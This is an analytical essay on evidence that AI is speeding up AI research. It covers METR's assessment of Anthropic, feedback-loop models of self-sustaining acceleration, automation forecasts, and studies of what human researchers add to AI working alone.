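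METR and Tadepalli may disagree more about how to assign credit than about what happened. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the labour nor the chips, and one could reasonably credit AI with both. If it would have bought them anyway, Tadepalli's accounting is better. Tadepalli thinks the lower AI share strengthens the case for regulations that restrict research compute, because such limits would keep a company from fully exploiting its faster researchers.

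However much AI has contributed, it seems to have done so mostly by helping people. METR wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". This is close to the definition of an augmentation stage and is the best evidence so far that a leading laboratory is in one.

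### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

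Readers can follow the argument from the AECI scores and the reasons to doubt it, but Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting most of the current acceleration to AI, so readers cannot check them. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing, so outside readers cannot tell which ones METR considered or how closely it examined them.

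The hidden evidence may not be decisive. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. An independent team with full access might therefore arrive at 1.4 or 2.5 without making a mistake. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the redacted material was commercially sensitive.

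### The risk reports and the "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, including the risk that the models automate research and development. METR's reviews of two of these reports show that the evidence and the company's position both changed quickly during 2026.

In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR agreed but found the evidence inadequate. Much of the case rested on a staff survey, which had only 16 respondents according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR criticised the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and pointed to its earlier finding that people judge such things badly.

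METR objected more broadly that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation. AI could speed up research substantially while people still did part of it, and METR thought this could contribute to the same danger. METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 mainly because of evidence from outside the report, such as its own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field.

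By August, acceleration had become the main question. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the company's position that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators.

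Reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so a difference of 0.03 is not meaningful, but "not yet by a factor of 2" gives readers a very different impression from "about 2". METR told Anthropic that "about 2" would have been more informative, and wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The report was also out of date when it appeared because, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it covered events only up to 15 July.

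In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

In early November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold it calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra sets out the two conditions in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models:

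- The company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research.
- It is plausible that the cause is AI automating research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. The second condition is fairly easy to meet, since the explanation only has to be plausible. Whether the first is met depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with a period that included Anthropic's slow stretch, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, so an acceleration of 1.9 by METR's measure could be lower by Anthropic's. But Claude Code was already available for the last eight months of METR's baseline. If it was speeding up research by then, METR's comparison understates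 how much progress has sped up since before AI.

### Discoveries outside the companies

Another way to look for faster research is to count its public results. In August, METR published *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. These records do not depend on access to a company or on its staff's impressions.

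Some of the three fields are better tests of progress towards AGI than others. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software during the first weeks of a project called Glasswing. A count of known flaws can rise steeply, but finding a flaw in a web browser does not make the next AI model better. A burst of discoveries may also come from applying a new tool to a backlog of old problems. The increase would show a change in the underlying rate only if it continued after the AI had worked through the easier problems.

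Algorithms are the closest of the three to AI research, but the most valuable ones may never appear in a public record. A laboratory that finds a much better way to train models has good reason to keep it secret, as Anthropic's explanation for its redactions suggests. Private research could therefore speed up without any increase in the rate of public discoveries.

Open contests avoid part of this problem because people can see how each improvement works. In one of them, the NanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The results come with a clear score and a record of who did what. In an April note on the speedrun, METR separated the contributions of people from those of AI agents. However, a method that works on a small model may not help with a very large one.

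### Why Google DeepMind's record looks different

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organizational investment.

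The two companies' code figures can be reconciled because they measure different things. Anthropic's 80% is the share of lines that Claude wrote, while Google DeepMind's 88% is the share of changes that involved a person. When an engineer asks an AI for a new feature, corrects its plan and merges the result, the work can count towards both. Anthropic reports that its engineers now correct Claude less often. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another instance of Claude. This figure covers whole sessions of one kind of task, so it is not directly comparable with Google DeepMind's.

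The companies' conclusions about pace are harder to reconcile, and Google DeepMind's position may have shifted. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He used the term broadly, to mean AI helping to build its successors.

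The October report and the November interview could both be accurate. Suppose that improvements became harder to find, which would have slowed progress by a quarter, but AI made research a third more productive. Progress would continue at the same pace, and a capability index would show a steady trend, even though AI was a major factor in the year's gains. A steady trend would therefore be weaker evidence against augmentation than it first appears.

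Timing could also matter. If a laboratory's pace doubled only in the last three months of a year, its average for that year would be 1.25 times the old rate, which is hard to distinguish from noise in an index. Google DeepMind might be going through the same change as Anthropic, but a few months later.

Other explanations would make Anthropic's result less remarkable. Anthropic progressed slowly before late 2025, so a laboratory that had kept up a faster pace throughout would show less acceleration even if both were now progressing equally fast. Anthropic may also have gained more from hiring and experiment compute than METR allows for, just as Google DeepMind credited Argon's score to ordinary investment. The two internal indexes might also show different trends if applied to the same models.

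AI may also actually help Anthropic more than it helps other laboratories. If labour and compute are poor substitutes for each other, a laboratory with plenty of chips and too few researchers gains much more from AI assistance than one whose experiments are waiting for chips. Anthropic may also have reorganized its research around AI sooner.

OpenAI's records cannot show whether progress has sped up. The company's internal time horizon, which Naam compared with extrapolations from capability scores, is a single figure for how long a task its models could complete, so it cannot show a change in pace. Altman's report that scientists felt two or three times more productive is another estimate of individual output. Altman has, however, supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Evaluators could rule out several of these explanations if they could score all three companies'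 unreleased models on one index, date the models by when staff first used them, and compare the growth of experiment compute.

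## Whether the feedback could sustain itself without more human labour

Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep adding staff and chips, so no one can tell from their records whether AI's help alone would keep progress accelerating. Acceleration is self-sustaining if it needs no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, even if people still do part of the research. A laboratory with a fixed staff of 500 researchers would meet this definition if its AI kept raising their productivity fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the work.

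### The loop and its threshold

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the loop to three quantities. *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *C* is AI capability, and *Ȧ* is how much new algorithmic improvements raise *A* in a given period.

- **From *A* to *C*.** Better algorithms get more capability out of the same training compute.
- **From *C* to *Ȧ*.** More capable AI helps researchers find new improvements faster. These add to *A*, and the loop starts again.
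- **From *A* to *Ȧ* directly.** Past improvements change how hard the next ones are to find, usually for the worse.

Each arrow has an elasticity. Acceleration sustains itself if

(elasticity of *Ȧ* to *A*) + (elasticity of *C* to *A*) × (elasticity of *Ȧ* to *C*) > 1

The threshold is one because the growth rate of efficiency is *Ȧ*/*A*, which rises only if the flow of improvements (*Ȧ*) increases by a larger percentage than efficiency (*A*) does.

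The cases below use invented numbers and differ only in how much AI helps research. In all of them, the direct elasticity is 0.6, efficiency takes 12 months to double the first time, and a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%.

| Invented case | Sum of elasticities | Months for 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives no help | 0.6 | 12 | 15.8 | 20.9 | 27.6 |
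| The loop fizzles | 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| The loop accelerates | 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |

Even the loop that fails to sustain itself produces four doublings in about 60 months, compared with 76 months without AI. Augmentation can therefore bring AGI sooner without ever starting a self-sustaining acceleration.

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes so much less time than the one before that efficiency would become infinite in less than eight years, which is impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such growth requires the time for one trip round the loop to shrink towards zero. The eleventh doubling in the invented case would take three months. If a laboratory needs at least three months to train and test a new model, later doublings can be shorter only if each new model is a bigger improvement than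 the last. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would never become infinite.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the same threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

reproduction number = (potential gain in research productivity × share of the gain that survives) / increase in difficulty

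Suppose a better model could make research 8% more productive, but code review and queues for chips cancel half of that gain. The progress that produced the model has also made further improvements 5% harder to find. The reproduction number is then 4/5, or 0.8, so the gains shrink with each trip round the loop. If the company automates its reviews and keeps three quarters of the gain, the number rises to 6/5, or 1.2, which crosses the threshold of 1 with the same model and perhaps the same people.

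A company's pace of progress is not enough to tell whether it is above the threshold. In Burtsev's model, a company with many staff and chips can progress quickly below the threshold, while one just above it may look ordinary for some time. Several companies can also cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's papers and tools, the number for the pair is 1.1.

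### The 15% estimate

To put real numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

"Research effort" combines human researchers, AI agents and experiment compute. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In the estimates used, efficiency and effort each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1.

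They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across many models, the rate at which ECI scores rise with training compute puts the last term at about 6.5. Gaining one ECI point then takes about 15% more efficiency on a logarithmic scale, or 17% as an ordinary percentage. With a return of 1, this requires the same percentage increase in research effort. The loop sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher supplies that extra effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

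The actual gain is roughly 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that uplift is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. To meet the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to raise research effort nearly twelvefold.

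These figures give a reproduction number of about 0.56. This is too low for acceleration to sustain itself, but the feedback would still have a large effect. If hiring or new chips made algorithms 1% more efficient, the feedback would eventually increase that gain to 1%/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%.

An average of 9% per point is probably too high. The fourfold uplift is self-reported and covers only labour, while research effort also includes experiment compute. If labour counts for half, as in Cotra's calculation, a fourfold uplift only doubles research effort, a gain of about 4.4% per point.

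But the average may also hide a steep rise. If the first 10 points brought an uplift of only 1.5 and the last 6 raised it to 4, each of those last 6 would have raised the uplift by about 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, and their conclusion that the loop is too weak applies to the period as a whole.

The threshold itself depends on how quickly algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that differ widely, partly because some cover only the first phase of training and others the whole process. If research effort triples each year, the estimates imply these thresholds:

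| Growth in efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough, but 4.4% would not. Research effort may also now be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster and efficiency growth has not sped up to match, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

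In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and regard the effect of capability on how fast algorithms improve as the most uncertain part. A laboratory could measure this effect more directly by randomly assigning similar teams to models a few ECI points apart and comparing how much research the teams complete.

### What the Anthropic findings change

The paper came out seven weeks before METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reassesses the links in the feedback loop in light of that assessment. AI seems to have added a lot of research labour at Anthropic while capability rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress, so the link from capability to labour looks much stronger than Davidson had thought. The link from labour to total research effort looks only slightly stronger. The doubled pace of progress counts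 against the view that extra labour barely helps without extra compute, but compute could still limit progress to several times today's pace.

The last link, from research effort to capability, also looks a bit stronger, because part of the acceleration seems to have come from progress being easier than expected. Davidson points out that if AI did not cause the faster progress, then research effort must produce more capability than people thought, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up. Overall, Davidson thinks the feedback "could still go either way".

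On a rough calculation, the new evidence might raise the estimated gain in research effort per ECI point from 4.4% to about 8%, which is still short of 15%. This assumes that the uplift rose from the 4 that staff reported in March to Cotra's estimate of about 10 in the autumn. With labour counting for half, research effort would have grown by a factor of about 1.6. Anthropic's models would probably have gained at least five or six ECI points over those months, judging by their average pace since February 2025. If the spring uplift was really Kwa's 2.8, the gain is about 12% per point. These figures combine a survey with two indirect estimates, so they are better evidence that the loop is getting stronger than of when it will cross the threshold.

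Tadepalli (2026), *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that the uplift is anywhere near this large, and tests it by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 7 would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3.

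Asking people about trade-offs probably produces more careful answers than asking how many times faster they feel. But these answers measure only the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already a capable coding model, so they leave out any gain from earlier AI. They also come from a company other than Anthropic, which could ask its own staff the same question with no AI as the alternative.

### What could weaken the loop

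Elasticities can fall as the loop runs, and they would if compute for experiments were scarce. In the earlier formula with equal weights and σ at 0.5, a 1% rise in labour at first makes research 0.5% faster. After AI has raised labour tenfold with no extra compute, another 1% rise makes research only 0.09% faster. The AI would help each researcher as much as before, but the laboratory would get much less progress from it.

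Human judgement could run short in the same way if AI speeds up every part of research except the choice of what to try. The agents also need chips, so a laboratory whose AI keeps improving may be unable to run enough copies of it.

A shortage of training compute could matter even if research itself went smoothly. Some algorithms give much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. An extreme version in the paper's appendix is

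capability = (*A* or *T*, whichever is smaller) × *T*

where *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. Past progress seems to have favoured large scales, which supports a milder version of this limit. However, laboratories may have found such algorithms because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different ones.

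Data may also limit the feedback. Much of what counts as algorithmic progress may come from better training data, and some of those gains, such as filtering out poor text, can be made only once.

AI may also speed up some algorithms and not others. Suppose a training run has two necessary processes that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the run costs $55 million instead of $100 million. Even if that process became free, the run would still cost $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress accelerates until most of the cost comes from the part that AI cannot improve. A spurt could look exactly like the start of a lasting acceleration. In the METR note, the two economists write that there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of these obstacles, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

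### Fast progress on narrow tasks

The loop could also accelerate through narrow capability alone, without leading to AGI. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, only skill at improving algorithms has to feed back into research for efficiency to accelerate. AI might become far better than people at speeding up training code, where improvement can be measured by timing the code, but improve slowly at managing a project or treating a patient.

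This outcome is plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems. The gains would probably extend to mathematics, games and most programming, so the AI would look extremely capable in some fields and ordinary in others. Narrow progress could also suddenly become broad. An AI that was only trying to raise benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning after release, and those models could then learn less well-defined skills.

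Tadepalli thinks people reading METR's findings have overlooked this gap. The findings concern the automation of AI research, which people who expect AGI to take a long time often accept is coming. They doubt that it leads quickly to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, because companies would still have to collect data in fields outside AI research. METR's assessment provides no evidence on that step.

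### When AI might take over the research

In February, Kwa published a deliberately cautious forecast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026, and that this share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it. People do the remaining tasks, which limit the pace of research, as in Amdahl's law.

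With values in the middle of Kwa's ranges, going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes a roughly two-millionfold increase in effective compute. In Kwa's model, efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together. At that constant pace, the increase would take less than six years. The full model, in which compute growth slows after 2029 and improvements become harder to find, has a median date in 2032. The forecast therefore needs several more years of rapid growth, but not runaway feedback. At 99% automation, people would still be doing the last 1%, so this would still be augmentation, though an extreme form of it.

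Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and describes its inputs as educated guesses. He could not test the model on past data because AI automated so little research before 2025. Slow automation and steeply diminishing returns delay the date most. The weight given to labour makes little difference because labour and compute both grow quickly. However, Kwa's weights, between 0.12 and 0.35, are hard to reconcile with the later findings. Even at 0.35, labour uplift would have to be about 14-fold for algorithms to improve 2.5 times faster.

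Other forecasts made before METR's assessment predicted earlier dates but were still uncertain. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. In May, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

The assessment brought some forecasts forward sharply. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, had built a much more detailed model than Kwa's. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026, as the group thinks METR's figures imply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They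 put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

They say a superhuman AI researcher exists, roughly, when a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. That is close to Cotra's "parity", so people might still be contributing to the research at that point. The group's methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic reports about its own staff and automation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If Anthropic's acceleration was temporary, most of these dates are too early.

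Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's worth of ordinary progress now takes six months, and each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before. The times would be 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, so any number of years' worth of progress would fit within one year. If the pace instead stayed at twice the old one, that year would bring only two years' worth of progress.

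The extrapolation therefore assumes that each gain makes the next one come faster, which the model of Cunningham and colleagues leaves open. It also relies on METR conclusions whose evidence Cotra could not see, and her estimate of the uplift is very uncertain. Still, her view has changed a lot, since in April she expected people to remain useful to AI research for about five more years.

Naam (2026) argues the opposite in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects it to progress very rapidly compared with almost any other technology. But he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The calibration gives a similar gap if the uplift is lower than Anthropic's staff say. With labour counting for half, an uplift of 2 to 3 over the same 16 ECI points would leave the loop about 4.5 to 7 times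 too weak.

Naam also argues that benchmarks and time horizons overstate what AI can do in real research, and that large gains on them bring much smaller gains in useful output. Keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing.

Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's findings weaken that argument because the pace at one leading company has probably risen, although a doubling is not runaway acceleration. The findings do less to weaken his arguments about diminishing returns and messy real-world work, which the AECI barely tests. Naam admits that he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

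If better internal models let a laboratory improve faster and faster, the leader should pull away from its rivals. Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind had seemed well behind six months earlier but has caught up in public releases with Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon, even though it reports much less acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. The leaders may still be further ahead with unreleased models. But a laboratory that can catch up without much help from its own AI must be making progress through other means, such as chips, data or its researchers' judgement.

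## What people still add to AI working alone

If researchers' judgement still matters to a laboratory's progress, AI should do better with those researchers than it does alone. The augmentation stage ends for a given task once AI alone does as well as AI and researchers together, in the same time and at the same cost, even if people keep taking part.

Uplift compares a person who has AI with a person who doesn't, so it cannot show when the person adds nothing to what the AI could do alone. Suppose a job takes a researcher ten hours alone and one hour with an AI, but the AI alone also takes one hour. The uplift is tenfold, yet the researcher adds nothing. Similarly, people were still involved in about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, but this is weak evidence that they added anything, since some of those changes might have turned out just as well without them.

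### Chess after Deep Blue

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but for years afterwards people and computers together played better than computers alone. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which players could consult computers or other people. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers at once. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov credited their skill at "coaching" the computers to look deeply into the right positions. He also wrote that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop.

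Cramton and Stephen added a lot to their chess programs without being especially good at chess themselves. They had to decide which positions to examine longer and which suggestions to trust, a skill close to what researchers call judgement. Those decisions mattered less as the programs improved.

Nobody knows exactly when people stopped improving on the computer's play in freestyle chess. The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work in a 2013 book, but by November of that year he was writing that a turning point might be near. Later evidence is harder to interpret because strong programs rarely lose. In correspondence chess, which allows computers and gives players days for each move, most games between leading players now end in draws. A person who finds a slightly better move than the computer gains nothing if both moves lead to a draw.

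If Cowen was about right, people kept helping chess computers play better for some sixteen years after one first beat the world champion in a match. An AI that outperforms the best unaided researchers would therefore not by itself end the augmentation stage. But chess is only one case, and AI is now improving much faster than chess programs did then, so the equivalent period in AI research could be far shorter.

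### Teams in other fields

Chess teams were unusual in doing so well. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. Teams tended to do worse on decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, and better when they had to create something, though only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating something. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved models like today's.

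Adding AI also usually helped when people alone did better than the AI, but adding people usually hurt when the AI alone did better. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a person who is right 70% of the time overrules it in 20 of them. If those 20 are typical cases, the AI would have got 18 right and the person gets 14, so the team's score drops to 86. If the person instead overrules the AI in only ten cases, including six of its mistakes, and gets seven of the ten right, the team's score rises to 93. A person who is worse than the AI overall can still improve the result, but only by knowing when the AI is wrong.

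In two trials, doctors using GPT-4 did not measurably outperform GPT-4 alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it and about 92% for GPT-4 alone. In a 2025 trial, the same group asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients' care. GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by about six and a half points, which brought them level with GPT-4 alone. But both trials used cases that were already written up, so the doctors could not examine a patient or notice something the notes left out.

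*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a study of 991 people, forecasts made with assistants based on GPT-4 Turbo were roughly a quarter more accurate than those made with a weaker assistant. This measures how much the AI helped people, so it doesn't show what the people added.

### Choosing the next step in research

On AI research with a fixed goal, Claude already outperforms skilled people who work without it. It did so in speeding up training code and in the project on weak supervisors, although the agents in that project worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two researchers. The agents' result also carried over poorly to production-scale models. Experienced researchers could still add a great deal to such a project if they can tell which findings will hold up at full scale.

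Anthropic has tested a smaller kind of judgement, deciding what to try next. It took 129 moments from early 2026 when its researchers had just started on what turned out to be a detour. They were using Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. Several Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another instance of Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview (April 2026) won 64%.

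These figures make the models look better than they are, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher went wrong. To check whether the judge simply preferred Claude's ideas, the company ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher made a strong move. On those, the models won only about 20% of the time.

Taken together, the two results allow a rough calculation. Let *q* be the share of decisions on which researchers go astray, and ignore ties. The model then has the better idea in this share of all decisions:

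0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

The model has the better idea in more than half of decisions only if researchers go astray over 68% of the time. If they go astray 20% of the time, the model has the better idea in about 29% of decisions, and handing it every decision would make the research worse. But a researcher who could always recognize the better of the two ideas would improve those 29% of decisions, so the pair would do better than either alone. Real researchers would gain less, since they evidently did not recognize when they were going astray.

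### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on a whole series of experiments rather than a single next step, and separated the choice of experiments from the programming. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A fixed assistant, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to do next. Human experts worked in the same way with the same assistant. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI.

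The main score measures how efficiently the model uses the chip:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed for the same result

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it typically needed about 17 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40. The 95% interval, from 1.15 to 4.37, corresponds to 9 to 35 hours. The human standard was high because the model was compared with the best human attempt at each task, and the 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind and were paid to read up on the field beforehand. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5.

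But the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. TasteVal is closer to Deep Blue's match with Kasparov than to the freestyle tournament, because it does not compare a team of expert and AI with the AI alone.

In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times faster. This shows how much a better model helps a person. Comparing those results with Fable 5's attempts at the same script on its own would show what people add.

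The TasteVal transcripts suggest that a person could help distinguish real improvements from chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. This weakness may not last, since a developer could train a model to repeat its experiments.

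A more serious limitation is that every TasteVal task comes with a quick and reliable score. Researchers at the frontier often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The experts never tried the tasks without the scoring method, and might have done just as badly.

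Models also produced few original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used Fable 5.0 to classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions contained none either. About 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% substantially changed a known component. The comparison therefore does not show that people still contribute originality. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

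The speed at which models reach good results is improving faster than the quality of their final results. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final submissions doubles only about every 15 months. A laboratory has less and less reason to involve a person if it wants a decent answer cheaply, but it may still have good reason to if it wants the best possible answer.

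Whether AI progress could sustain itself also depends on how much of the work still needs people. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the model of Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress became self-sustaining under most of the model's assumptions if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, progress became self-sustaining only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. These results are extrapolated from small tasks.

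### Choosing the question

TasteVal gives every participant the problem, so it doesn't test how well they choose one. That skill is harder to test because even experienced researchers often disagree about which research is worth doing.

Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had judged which proposal in each pair was better, and other researchers would agree with them an estimated 77% of the time. The test measures only how closely a model's choices match the researchers'. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also disagree with them, and only the results of the research could show which choices were better.

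Models have done worse on tests that leave more decisions to them. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI's research ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

METR has found the same weakness in AI research. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's researchers scored new tests of AI that models had designed. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In June, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had solved some software problems that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information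 to prioritize.

Mythos 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at work that a computer can check. METR (2026) still thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. If the remaining gap is mostly in choosing which questions to ask and what to measure, people could do little of the work and still determine much of its value.

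### The apple-picking model

Agents can improve on the best human work without being able to replace the people who did it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this by comparing an algorithm's undiscovered improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but cannot reach the high ones. A person picks slowly but can reach them all. If *λ* is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

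apples left = *λ*e^(−*h* − *a*) + (1 − *λ*)e^(−*h*)

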